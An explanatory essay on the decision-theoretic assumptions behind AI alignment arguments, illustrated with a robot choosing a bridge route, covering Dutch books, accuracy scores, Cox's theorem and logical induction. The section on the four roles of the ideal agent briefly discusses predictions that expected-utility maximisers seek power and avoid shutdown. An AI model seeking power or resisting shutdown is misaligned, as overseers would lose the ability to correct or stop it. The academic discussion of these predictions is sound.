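# Probabilistic Belief, Expected Utility and Correspondence Truth as Assumptions of AI Alignment Arguments

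## What the three assumptions say and what they are used for

AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems act reliably in line with human values and intentions. Much of its theory describes an ideal agent that economists, statisticians and philosophers worked out before the field existed. This agent assigns each statement a *credence*, a degree of belief expressed as a probability from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and revises its credences by a fixed rule when it learns something. It also has a *utility function*, which assigns each outcome a number representing the agent's preferences. The agent chooses the act with the highest *expected utility*, the average utility of the act's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Its beliefs are true when they correspond to a world that exists independently of them.

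One defence of probabilistic belief is that an agent with any other kind of credences would accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Representation theorems support expected utility by deriving a utility function from axioms about preference. The correspondence theory is one of several accounts of truth that philosophers have offered. Alignment arguments mostly take as given an agent that already fits these assumptions, and concern what it would do or how to build one.

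### The agent as a utility maximiser

Levine (2026) summarizes the whole picture in *Math for AI Safety*, an invitation to mathematicians to work on the subject. At each moment the world is in some state that the agent cannot see directly. The agent receives an observation with partial information about the state, and then acts. The world moves to a new state, which depends on the old state, the action and chance.

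To cope with this, the agent carries a world-model that gives the probability of each observation in each state, and the probability of each next state given the present state and the action. The agent's belief is a set of credences over the possible states. Before a new observation arrives, the agent uses the next-state probabilities to update these credences. Afterwards it *conditionalises*, which means that it uses Bayes's rule to set its new credence in each state to its old credence in that state given the observation.

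Then it chooses. A policy, written π, is a rule that picks the next action from everything the agent has seen and done so far. Together with the world-model, a policy fixes a probability Q_π(τ) for every complete course of events τ, and the utility function gives each course of events a number u(τ). The agent adopts the policy that makes this sum as large as possible:

expected utility of π = Σ Q_π(τ) × u(τ), summed over every τ

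For a single decision, this reduces to multiplying the act's utility in each possible state by the credence in that state and adding the results, which is the rule that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* gives.

The probabilities in the sum come from the agent's own model, which may not match the world. Levine gives the example of a drone that delivers pizza. Its goal is harmless, but its map labels a highway as the delivery address, so it sets the pizza down in traffic. He also considers it a serious drawback that the picture assumes unlimited computation, since exact updates take a great deal of computation and the number of possible courses of events grows exponentially.

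### A robot at a bridge

A smaller example shows all the parts with numbers. A delivery robot has to reach an address across a river, and it can take either the near bridge or a detour. Its credence that the bridge is closed is 0.2. Choosing the bridge has a utility of 10 if the bridge is open and −10 if it is closed, because the robot would then have to turn back and would arrive very late. The detour has a utility of 4 either way. The expected utility of choosing the bridge is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6, which is higher than the detour's 4, so the robot heads for the bridge.

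On the way it receives a report from a roadside sensor: "closed". The sensor is imperfect. It reports "closed" with probability 0.9 when the bridge is closed, and with probability 0.2 when the bridge is open. Picture a hundred mornings that fit the robot's model. On 20 of them the bridge is closed, and the sensor reports so on 18. On the other 80 the bridge is open, and the sensor wrongly reports "closed" on 16. That makes 34 reports of "closed", of which 18 are right:

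new credence = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.18 / 0.34 ≈ 0.53

Crossing now has an expected utility of about −0.6, and the robot takes the detour.

| What the robot has learned | Credence that the bridge is closed | Expected utility of crossing | Expected utility of the detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.20 | 6 | 4 | Cross |
| Sensor reports "closed" | 0.53 | −0.6 | 4 | Detour |
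| Sensor reports "open" | 0.03 | 9.4 | 4 | Cross |

The robot takes the detour once its credence c that the bridge is closed exceeds 0.3. Crossing is worth 10(1 − c) − 10c, or 10 − 20c, which equals the detour's value of 4 when c is 0.3. The robot can therefore take the detour even when it thinks the bridge is probably open. The threshold depends only on the utilities. If crossing had a utility of −50 instead of −10 when the bridge is closed, the threshold would drop to 0.1, and the robot would take the detour before receiving any sensor readings.

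The same numbers determine how much a sensor reading is worth. With probability 0.34 the sensor will report "closed" and the robot will settle for 4; with probability 0.66 it will report "open" and the robot will cross, with an expected payoff of about 9.4. The average is 7.56, against 6 without a report, so a reading is worth taking if it reduces the payoff by less than 1.56. The robot needs no curiosity to value the reading, since an agent of this type, as Levine observes, values information only as a means.

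Two parties with the same utilities can still decide differently because their credences differ, so giving a machine the right values is only part of making it do what its owner would want. Suppose the robot's owner has exactly the robot's utilities but has not seen the report. At a credence of 0.2, the owner would cross, while the robot goes the long way round. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) raises this problem for AI assistance games, models in which an AI system tries to satisfy a human's preferences.

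### Map and territory

This arithmetic does not depend on whether the bridge is actually closed. Writers on alignment often call an agent's representation of the world the *map* and the world itself the *territory*. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Useful Idea of Truth* explains that an agent needs both notions because its beliefs determine its predictions, which sometimes disagree with the outcomes that reality determines. The essay imagines an AI that has stored a high probability of daytime and then sees a night sky after someone ships its computer to another continent. The AI can write "night" into its memory, but it knows that nothing it writes there will change the colour of the sky.

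The statement "the bridge is closed" is true or false, while the robot's credence of 0.53 in it is neither, though it can be closer to the truth or further from it. If the bridge was open all along, the robot lost some time but made no mistake in reasoning, because it chose the better option given the information it had.

The case is worse when the robot's model is wrong. Suppose fog has settled on the river and the sensor now reports "closed" on 60 per cent of the mornings when the bridge is open, while the robot's model still puts the figure at 20 per cent. When the sensor reports "closed", the bridge is now closed only 27 per cent of the time (0.18 out of 0.66). That is below the threshold of 0.3, so crossing would be the better bet. The robot still computes 0.53 and takes the detour. Its credences obey the laws of probability, it updates them correctly, and it maximises expected utility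 given those credences. The error is in the model's figure for the sensor, and neither of the first two assumptions requires that figure to be accurate.

### Four roles in alignment writing

People who write about alignment use this ideal agent as a prediction of what advanced AI will be like, a target for designing it, a model of human values, and a standard for their own thinking. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) distinguish the first three uses, which much of the debate does not do, and raise different objections to each.

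The best-known prediction is that capable agents will seek power whatever they ultimately want, because power helps with almost any goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to make this precise. He supposes that an observer knows nothing about an agent's final goals, and represents this ignorance by drawing the agent's utility function at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. He then asks whether most such functions would lead the agent towards options that carry more power. To connect what the agent wants with what it does, he assumes that it maximises expected utility. He calls this assumption substantive but standard in the relevant literature, and he doubts the usual justification for it, which is that optimisation will eliminate any agent open to sure losses. He concludes that the claim about power holds some truth, but that it is often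 impossible to rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals.

The ideal has been a design target since at least Soares and Fallenstein (2014), *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They compare it to the full game tree in chess, which no computer can build, but without the idea of which nobody could explain why a practical chess heuristic ought to work. They argue that too much is left open by the obvious recipe for an intelligent agent, which is to encode some preferences as a utility function and take the action with the most expected utility. The recipe doesn't specify which possible realities the agent considers, which actions count as available, or what "would happen" if a deterministic program did something that it will not in fact do. The bridge example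 looks easy because its two states, two acts and short list of payoffs are given in advance.

Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a less demanding proposal for systems in which a controller directs several language models and software tools. They do not require the language models to be Bayesian, and they cite evidence that these models do not reliably update by Bayes' rule. They want the controller to hold credences about a few things that matter to the task, such as whether a piece of code will pass all its tests. The controller should update these credences on each message it receives and call another tool only when the expected improvement exceeds the cost, which is the same calculation the robot makes about the price of a sensor reading.

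A design can also adopt the assumptions about belief without the one about choice. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) want to train a system to estimate the probability of statements that are each true or false of the world. The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the credences that result from conditionalising a starting set of credences on the data. The predictor has no utility function over outcomes, and its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. In the bridge example, it would give 0.53 and have no preference about which way the robot went. Separate code decides whether to release an answer, and withholds it if the predicted harm is too great. An earlier paper on the same design, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), divides the system into a world model that proposes causal theories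 and an inference machine that answers questions from them, both "ideally Bayesian". Bengio and colleagues distinguish the posterior from the truth. The posterior can be wrong because of thin data or a bad starting point, and their safety argument holds relative to the posterior, not the truth.

Arguments about human values usually use a weaker form of the ideal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the most common version, Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability that a person makes a choice is proportional to exp(β × the expected utility of that choice). The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. For example, a driver at the bridge has a credence of 0.2, and crossing has an expected utility of 6 for them, while the detour has 4. The driver picks at random if β is 0, crosses about 88 per cent of the time if β is 1, and almost always crosses if β is large. Algorithms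 that learn from human behaviour find the utilities that would make the observed choices likely under this formula. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people depart from the ideal in systematic ways, which random noise does not capture. Even a perfectly rational driver might take the detour either because they think the bridge is closed or because they dread being late, and Levine points out that behaviour alone cannot distinguish these explanations without further assumptions.

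Researchers also use the ideal in their own reasoning. In *Bayesian Mindset*, Karnofsky calls expected utility a "North Star", an unreachable ideal that can still guide a decision. He recommends tying opinions to observations one expects to make, and he finds credences by imagining a ticket that pays $100 if a forecast comes true. On fully self-driving cars by 2030, he would not pay $80 for the ticket and would not sell it for $20, so his credence is between 0.2 and 0.8. The approach is appealing because two people who disagree can find out whether they differ about the facts or about what they want. Karnofsky acknowledges that it leads people to neglect considerations that are hard to state as predictions, that it tempts them to give an unlikely event 1 per cent "just because who knows", and that it has a limited track record as a practical method.

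These uses have to be judged by different criteria. The prediction is wrong if advanced AI behaves otherwise. A design target is poor if nobody can build it or if the result would be dangerous, and a standard for reasoning is poor if people who follow it judge worse. Evidence against one use can therefore be irrelevant to another, or even support it. Karnofsky grants that people probably do not act even roughly as expected-utility maximisers, and he treats that as a reason to practise. Language models update erratically, which counts against describing them as Bayesian agents, but Papamarkou and colleagues give it as one reason to put a Bayesian controller above them. If expected-utility maximisers do tend to seek power and avoid shutdown, the prediction becomes more important and the design target less attractive, which is one of the reasons Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give for building something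 else.

An assumption can cover several claims even when it plays a single role. The forum post *What are we assuming about utility functions?* distinguishes the claim that the first AI of roughly human ability will act like a utility maximiser from the claim that AI will come to do so as it moves far beyond human ability. It also distinguishes the claim that a utility function is a useful model of people's present preferences from the claim that a person's values would settle into one after enough reflection. A commenter uses this second distinction to defend utility theory against the evidence that people's actual choices are inconsistent, treating the theory as an account of what people can coherently value on reflection.

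A failure in one role does spread to another when an argument takes the second role's input from the first. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reconstruct such a chain: if rationality requires maximising expected utility, and intelligence brings rationality, then any sufficiently intelligent agent that acts on human values must eventually represent those values as a utility function. Someone who rejects either premise has no reason to accept the conclusion. Engineering can create a similar link, as when a robot learns its utilities by fitting the Boltzmann formula to its owner's driving. If the owner takes detours out of nervousness, but the robot infers a preference for long routes, it will maximise expected utility for a preference its owner never had.

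## Why degrees of belief are taken to be probabilities

The robot at the bridge began with a credence of 0.2 that the bridge was closed and 0.8 that it was open. Suppose a second robot has a credence of 0.6 in each. It can still multiply utilities by credences and pick the action with the larger total. Anyone who holds *probabilism*, the view that rational credences must be probabilities, has to explain what is wrong with this robot. Philosophers have argued that it would buy bets that together guarantee a loss, and that other credences would be more accurate whether the bridge is open or closed. A third argument, from the physicist Richard Cox, starts from conditions that any numerical measure of plausibility would have to meet.

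### The axioms and the updating rule

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the probability axioms in this form:

1. Every credence lies between 0 and 1.
2. A tautology, such as "the bridge is closed or it is not closed", has credence 1.
3. If A and B cannot both be true, the credence in "A or B" is the credence in A plus the credence in B.

The bridge must be open or closed and cannot be both, so the two credences have to add up to 1, but the second robot's add up to 1.2.

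These axioms concern credences held at one time. Conditionalisation, the rule that took the first robot from 0.2 to 0.53, connects credences before and after the agent learns something. It uses the old credence in a statement H given the evidence E, which is a ratio:

cr(H | E) = cr(H and E) / cr(E)

The rule applies when the agent becomes certain of E. Richard Jeffrey generalised it to experiences that change the agent's credence in E without making it certain. If static garbles the transmission and the robot is only 70 per cent confident that the sensor reported "closed", it averages its credences given each report, 0.53 and 0.03, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, which gives 0.38.

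### Bets that lose for certain

Frank Ramsey mentioned the betting argument in passing in his 1926 paper "Truth and Probability", and Bruno de Finetti made it central to his account of probability in 1937. The argument assumes that an agent with credence q in a statement regards $q as a fair price to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. A bookmaker can then sell the second robot tickets on "closed" and "open" for $0.60 each. The robot pays $1.20 and gets back $1 whichever statement is true, so it loses $0.20. If its credences were both 0.4, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from it for a total of $0.80 and collect $1 either way. A set of bets that guarantees the agent a loss is called a *Dutch book*.

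The same method works against any breach of the third axiom. Suppose a robot has a credence of 0.1 that a flood has closed the bridge, 0.1 that repairs have closed it, and 0.3 that one or the other has, even though it knows that at most one of these happened. It will buy the ticket on "flood or repairs" for $0.30 and sell the two separate tickets for $0.10 each. It owes whatever it collects on the first ticket to the buyer of one of the others, so it always loses $0.10.

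The Dutch book theorem is that if an agent's betting prices break the probability axioms, some set of bets at those prices guarantees the agent a loss. John Kemeny and Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, showing that if the prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. The argument depends on the converse too, since the threat of a sure loss would be no reason to obey the axioms if obeying them didn't remove it. Its last premise is that being open to a sure loss in this way is irrational.

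One objection is that the robot can decline to bet. It may also never meet a bookmaker, or it may meet a foolish one who takes the wrong side of both bets, giving it a sure gain of $0.20. Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech book", and uses it to ask why the possible loss should count for more than the possible gain. His answer is that a sensible agent accepts favourable bets as well as fair ones. A robot with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would also make a sure gain if someone sold it both tickets for $0.40 each. Any agent can therefore make a sure gain, but only an agent that breaks the axioms can lose for certain on bets that each look acceptable to it.

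Ramsey seems to have had another reply in mind, which is that the bookmaker only illustrates a fault the robot already has. The two tickets together are worth exactly a dollar, but the robot values them at a total of $1.20 when it considers them one at a time. Its choices would depend on how someone described the options, which Ramsey thought absurd. The robot would still value the tickets inconsistently if it refused to bet.

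The weakest step is the link between credences and prices. According to the newer edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Hedden points out that this link presupposes part of the conclusion. The usual calculation for a $0.60 ticket on "closed" weights the possible gain of $0.40 by 0.6, the credence in "closed", and the possible loss of $0.60 by 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The expected gain and loss are equal, so the ticket looks fair. But the second robot's credence in "open" is also 0.6. If it weighted the loss by that credence, it would value the ticket at 0.6 × 0.40 − 0.6 × 0.60 = −$0.12 and turn it down. It would consider $0.50 a fair price, and at that price the two tickets together cost exactly the dollar they return.

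Bets that are acceptable separately may also be unacceptable together. Someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might take either of two $2 bets but not both. Defenders can replace dollars with units of utility that add up properly, but then the argument depends on a theory of utility. In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey came to treat subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. On that reading, the case for probabilistic belief already relies on that theory. The case still applies to an agent that values bets in the standard way, as the ideal agent of alignment theory does, but it gives little reason to think that an agent without such preferences must have probabilistic beliefs.

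### Credences that are less accurate than they need be

James Joyce set out in 1998 to defend probabilism without bets, and Richard Pettigrew has since developed the approach. It treats accuracy as what makes credences good: a credence in a true statement is better the closer it is to 1, and a credence in a false statement is better the closer it is to 0. The most common measure is the Brier score, which adds up the squared distances from those ideals. Written as a penalty, so that lower is better, it gives the second robot this result if the bridge is closed:

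(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52

If the bridge is open, the two terms change places and the total is the same. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in both cases, so the robot can work out, without looking at the bridge, that they would be more accurate than its own.

| Credence in "closed" | Credence in "open" | Brier penalty if closed | Brier penalty if open |
|---|---|---|---|
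| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.28 | 0.08 |

The first robot's 0.2 and 0.8 do badly if the bridge is closed, but no other pair does better in both cases. The reason can be seen on a graph with the credence in "closed" on one axis and the credence in "open" on the other. The two possible truths are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the pairs that obey the axioms lie on the straight line between them. The Brier penalty is the squared distance to whichever point is the truth. The pair (0.6, 0.6) lies off the line, and the nearest point on the line, (0.5, 0.5), is closer to both ends. From a point already on the line, such as (0.2, 0.8), any move closer to one end is a move further from the other, even if it leaves the line.

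The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) states the general theorem. Suppose the measure of accuracy is continuous and *strictly proper*, which means that any set of probabilities has a better expected score than every alternative when the expectation is calculated with those probabilities. Then for any credences that break the probability axioms, some set of probabilities is more accurate however the world turns out, and no alternative is certain to be more accurate than that set. The remaining premise is that it is irrational to keep credences when an alternative is certain to be more accurate and nothing is certain to be more accurate than that alternative.

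The argument therefore depends heavily on the scoring rule. A simpler rule adds up the distances without squaring them. Under this rule, credences of 0.6 and 0.6 get a penalty of 1.0, and so do credences of 0.5 and 0.5, so the second robot has no reason to change. The rule can even give a lower penalty to credences that break the axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* gives a case with three possibilities, exactly one of which is true. A credence of one third in each gets a penalty of 4/3, while a credence of zero in each gets a penalty of 1, whichever possibility is true.

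To reject that rule, defenders of the accuracy argument need a reason that does not assume probabilism. Joyce first argued that if two sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them must be more accurate than either. Patrick Maher replied that Joyce's reasoning shows only that the halfway set is no less accurate, and that this weaker condition allows rules under which the argument fails. In 2009 Joyce offered a new argument, that any set of probabilities might be the objective chances, and that someone who learned that it was would have to adopt it. He concluded that no good measure should rank an alternative as more accurate in every case. Hájek answered that some probabilities, such as those assigned to statements about the chances themselves, may not be possible chances.

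A more modest reply builds on a remark of Ramsey's about toadstools. If someone must have the same degree of confidence that each yellow toadstool is unwholesome, the best degree is the proportion of them that are. Suppose that two of three statements are true and a person gives all three the same credence. The Brier score gives the lowest penalty at 2/3, as Ramsey's remark requires, while the plain-distance rule gives it at 1. Robert Williams and Pettigrew show that the continuous rules that meet this requirement and add up the penalties for separate statements are exactly the additive strictly proper rules. Adding up the penalties is open to dispute. Ben Levinstein argues that how much a statement matters can depend on how the world turns out. For example, a particular person's well-being matters far more to someone in a world where the two fall in love than in one where they never meet.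 If the weights vary in this way, the measure is no longer strictly proper and the argument for probabilism fails.

### Cox's theorem

Cox published his argument in 1946 and expanded it in 1961. It starts from assumptions about plausibility and does not use bets or scores. Cox assumed that the plausibility of a statement, given some information, is a single real number, and that logically equivalent statements have equal plausibility. He also assumed that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on the plausibility of A, and that the plausibility of "A and B" is some function F of the plausibility of A and the plausibility of B given A.

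Now consider "A and B and C". One can combine A with B first and then add C, or combine B with C first and then add A. The answers must agree, so for any plausibilities x, y and z that arise in this way,

F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z))

If F is continuous and strictly increasing, and the equation holds over the whole range of numbers, a change of scale turns F into multiplication. Given the assumption about "not A", the rescaled plausibilities of a statement and its negation then add up to 1. Cox concluded that any measure of plausibility that meets his conditions can be rescaled into a probability.

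The proof needs more than those conditions seem to provide. Cox assumed that F is twice differentiable, which reason does not obviously require, although later proofs assume less. A more serious gap is that a finite set of statements gives only finitely many values of x, y and z, so the equation need not hold at the values in between. Joseph Halpern constructed a finite counterexample in 1999. Jeff Paris's 1994 proof closes the gap by requiring statements whose plausibilities come arbitrarily close to every possible combination of values. A robot that considers only "open" and "closed" does not satisfy that condition, though one could imagine adding statements about endless independent lotteries.

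Cox's theorem does not rule out a robot that takes ordinary probabilities and reports each of them raised to the power 0.74, because the reported numbers are probabilities on another scale. If the underlying probabilities of "closed" and "open" are both 0.5, the robot reports about 0.6 for each. Those reports can be faulted only when something fixes what the numbers mean, such as a price or a score.

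Many critics would reject the first assumption of Cox's theorem, that a person's confidence in each statement can be represented by a single number. Someone may be "50 to 70 per cent sure" of a statement, or more confident of one statement than another without being able to say by how much. Epistemologists study both kinds of belief, but the theorem excludes them.

### Bets placed over time

None of this tells an agent what to do with its old credences when it learns something. David Lewis devised a betting argument for conditionalisation, which Paul Teller first published in 1973. Suppose that the first robot plans to raise its credence in "closed" to only 0.40 if the sensor reports "closed", instead of the 0.53 that conditionalisation gives. A bookmaker who knows the plan can offer these bets, each of which is fair by the robot's credences at the time:

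| Bet | Price to the robot | Payment if the report is "closed" | Payment if the report is "open" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a ticket on "the report is 'closed' and so is the bridge" | $18.00 | $100 if the bridge is closed | nothing |
| Buy a ticket on the report "open" | $34.94 | nothing | $52.94 |
| Buy a ticket on the report "closed" | $4.40 | $12.94 | nothing |
| After the report "closed", sell a ticket on "the bridge is closed" | none | receives $40, pays $100 if the bridge is closed | no sale |
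| Total, after the prices paid | | −$4.40 | −$4.40 |

The top two tickets amount to a $52.94 bet that the bridge is closed, with a refund if the sensor reports "open". If it reports "closed", the robot in effect sells that bet back for $40, so the bookmaker makes $12.94. The ticket on the report "closed" spreads that profit over both possible reports. If the robot planned to overreact instead, for example by moving to 0.70, the bookmaker would take the opposite side of every bet.

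The bookmaker must therefore know the 0.40 before the report arrives, to decide whether to buy or sell tickets and how large to make them. Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the bookmaker cannot do this if the agent arrives at 0.40 without having had a rule that would put it there. The argument counts against announcing or adopting a deviant rule, so *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) states its conclusion as a norm about how an agent should *plan* to update. A robot with a fixed updating rule in its software has such a plan, but a person who changes their mind in an unforeseen way may not.

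The possible pieces of evidence must also exclude one another. Suppose there are two sensors, north and south, and the robot knows that at least one has gone off. It gives a credence of 1/3 each to "north only", "south only" and "both". A message will truthfully name one sensor that has gone off. If the robot conditionalises on "north has gone off", its credence in "both" rises to 1/2, and the same is true for "south". A bookmaker can therefore buy a ticket that pays $100 if both have gone off from the robot for $33 before the message, and sell it back for $50 afterwards. Gallow uses such cases to argue that these betting arguments for conditionalisation are invalid, since an agent can follow the rule and still lose for certain. One reply is that the robot has misdescribed its evidence, which is that *the message named north*. If the message picks a sensor at random when both have gone off,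 conditionalising on that fact leaves the credence in "both" at 1/3. On this view, the betting arguments apply only when the agent can list in advance everything it might learn, with no overlaps.

Another argument for the same rule appeals to accuracy. The robot expects to receive the report "closed" on 34 mornings in a hundred, and expects the bridge to be closed on 18 of those. If accuracy is measured by a strictly proper score, the robot does best to plan on a credence of 18/34, or about 0.53, that the bridge is closed on those mornings. This argument too is about plans, which are judged by the robot's credences before the report.

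### No prior, no time to think, no source of hypotheses

An agent can satisfy all these requirements and still be badly wrong. Suppose three robots trust the same sensor and begin with credences of 0.01, 0.2 and 0.5 that the bridge is closed. After the sensor reports "closed", their credences rise to 0.04, 0.53 and 0.82. No bookmaker can guarantee a profit from any of them, and no alternative credences are certain to be more accurate. The requirements do not determine the starting credences, which statisticians call the *prior*. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, accepts that rationality permits some patterns of belief and forbids others, but does not dictate what to believe. Each robot will also expect its own credences to do best by a strictly proper score. *Reflective Bayesianism*, an essay on what Bayesian reasoners tend to assume about their own method, warns against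 treating that expectation as a sign of a good prior, because an agent can reasonably think that someone else knows more without knowing what that person believes.

The axioms also require *logical omniscience*, which is certainty about every logical consequence of what one believes. Suppose the robot is certain of every distance on its map and wonders whether some route visits forty addresses in under 90 kilometres. The distances determine the answer, so the axioms require a credence of 0 or 1 before the robot has calculated anything. Anyone who has done the calculation could exploit a credence of 0.5 to guarantee that the robot loses a bet, yet 0.5 may be the most sensible response to what it has worked out so far. Defenders can say that the axioms describe an ideal agent, or that coherence is one of several ideals and can be relaxed when computation would take too much time or memory.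 Bradley considers the Bayesian theory essentially correct for agents without such limits and develops a different theory for agents who have them.

Conditionalisation changes credences only in response to new observations, so it does not cover what an agent works out just by thinking. *Reflective Bayesianism* gives the example of an agent that does not know the factors of a large number. The agent can justifiably prefer the credences that an accurate factoring program would produce, even though adopting them is not an update on anything it has observed. Logical induction, a method for assigning credences to unproved statements, relaxes the demands on credences by requiring only that no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits at bounded risk.

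All of the arguments also start from a list of statements and require the credences in them to be consistent, without specifying how to draw up the list. If the bridge is open to walkers but has a barrier that stops wheeled machines, a robot that has only ever considered "open" and "closed" can obey every axiom and still have no credence in this third possibility. Conditionalising will not add the missing possibility, since it only redistributes credence among those already listed. It also cannot raise a listed possibility's credence from 0, because the numerator of the ratio is 0 whatever the robot learns.

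## Belief under limited computation

A robot that knows every distance on its map may still not know whether there is a route under a given length, even though the distances determine the answer. Any reasoner with finite time and memory likewise does not know most of what follows from its beliefs. Logical induction replaces the probability axioms with a standard that a limited reasoner can meet. Richard Jeffrey's account of updating loosens the rules for revising beliefs. Most practical methods keep the Bayesian ideal and approximate it.

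### Uncertainty about what already follows

A person can know exactly which program a computer runs without knowing what it will output. They may not have seen the coin toss that determined the input, or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, which they have not worked out. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) uses this example to distinguish uncertainty about logical facts, which the person could resolve by thinking alone, from uncertainty about the world, which they could resolve only with more evidence.

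The probability axioms do not allow a reasoner to be uncertain about the result of a calculation it has not done. Suppose the statement "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" is true. It then follows from arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. Under the axioms, a statement is at least as probable as anything that implies it, so the reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the statement is false, the same reasoning requires a credence of 0. A sensible credence for someone who has not done the calculation is about 0.1, which the axioms rule out in both cases.

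One fix is to require consistency only for implications the reasoner has already proved. Ian Hacking and Paul Christiano have both proposed versions of this. Garrabrant and colleagues observe that this approach doesn't specify what credence to hold before the reasoner has a proof, which is when it needs the credence.

### A market in unproved statements

Garrabrant and colleagues treat credences as prices. They start with a formal language, such as that of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Each sentence in the language has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner posts a price for each share, and a price of $0.75 represents a credence of 0.75.

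A slow *deductive process* adds proved sentences to a growing list. In the paper's main example, the list on day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. Difficult theorems therefore appear very late, and some sentences never appear because the axioms neither prove nor refute them.

A *trader* is a program that takes the day's number and all prices so far, including today's, as input and then buys or sells shares. Only efficient traders count, meaning those whose time to compute a strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ (polynomial time).

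It remains to define what counts as beating the market. Each day, one can value a trader's holdings in every way that the proofs so far leave open. The trader *exploits* the market if these valuations never fall below some fixed floor but rise without limit. Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at $0.50 for ever, a trader buys one share a day, and the proof appears on day 10:

| Day | Lowest valuation of the trader's position | Highest valuation |
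|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$0.50 | $0.50 |
| 9 | −$4.50 | $4.50 |
| 10 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 100 | $50.00 | $50.00 |

The trader can lose at most $4.50 and its gains have no limit, so it exploits the market. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B. Ten shares of A at $0.20 and ten of B at $0.30 cost $5. Once "A or B" is on the list, the twenty shares are worth at least $10 on every remaining valuation.

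The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficient trader exploits the market, and a reasoner whose prices satisfy it is a *logical inductor*. Garrabrant and colleagues present this as a weaker form of de Finetti's Dutch book condition, which protects only a logically omniscient reasoner. A logical inductor may sometimes lose money to someone who knows a logical fact it does not, as long as no efficient strategy can win an unlimited amount while risking only a bounded loss.

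*Market Logic I* points out that the criterion makes prices behave like probabilities only if classical logic is built into the market. The published version does this by letting traders bet on combinations such as "A and not B". An earlier draft used exchange rules instead. Under these rules, if a share of S costs $0.50 and a share of "not S" costs $0.45, a trader can buy both for $0.95 and swap the pair for a dollar. Such trades push the two prices towards a total of $1.

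### How the algorithm sets the day's prices

The reasoner has to post prices that traders cannot exploit, but the traders' orders can depend on those prices. A program that bought whenever the price was below $0.50 and sold otherwise would trade at every price. To prevent this, Garrabrant and colleagues require each trader's orders to change continuously with prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then make no trade at some price in between.

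For example, one trader values a share at $0.10 and buys 100 × (0.10 − p) shares at price p, where a negative number means selling. Another values it at $0.40 and buys 50 × (0.40 − p). At $0.20, the first sells ten shares and the second buys ten, so the reasoner who posts that price neither gains nor loses by trading with both. If the two traders together were net buyers at every price, the reasoner could post $1, at which no purchase can make a profit.

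The full algorithm does this for many sentences and traders at once. Each day it includes more traders from a list of all efficient traders and merges their orders into those of a single "supertrader". The merging ensures that if any trader on the list could exploit the market, the supertrader could too. The algorithm then searches for prices at which the supertrader has nothing to gain and uses them as the day's credences. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable procedure of this kind exists for any deductive process.

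### What the prices come to reflect

Most proofs about logical inductors show that if the prices lacked some good property, an efficient trader could exploit them. Suppose a price kept falling below $0.40 and rising above $0.60 forever. A trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at the next high, making at least $0.20 each time with no more than $0.40 at stake. Since no efficient trader can do this, every price must converge. The limiting prices obey the probability axioms, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every contradiction.

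A procedure that waited for proofs could also eventually assign probability 1 to every theorem. Logical inductors can become confident sooner. Take a very slow program that returns 0, 1 or 2 for every input, and suppose that no single proof covers all inputs. The claim that it returns one of these values on a particular input can be proved by running the program, though this may take a million days. The claims are quick to write down, one for each day. A trader could buy the day's claim whenever it cost less than $0.95, wait for the program to finish, collect $1 and repeat. The price of the nth claim must therefore get close to $1 by day n and stay close on later days, long before the program finishes. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

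When no efficient program can find a pattern, the prices match the frequencies. If the distant digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches $0.10. The prices are also calibrated in the long run, so roughly 80 per cent of claims priced near $0.80 are true. A sentence that the axioms leave undecided keeps a price strictly between $0 and $1.

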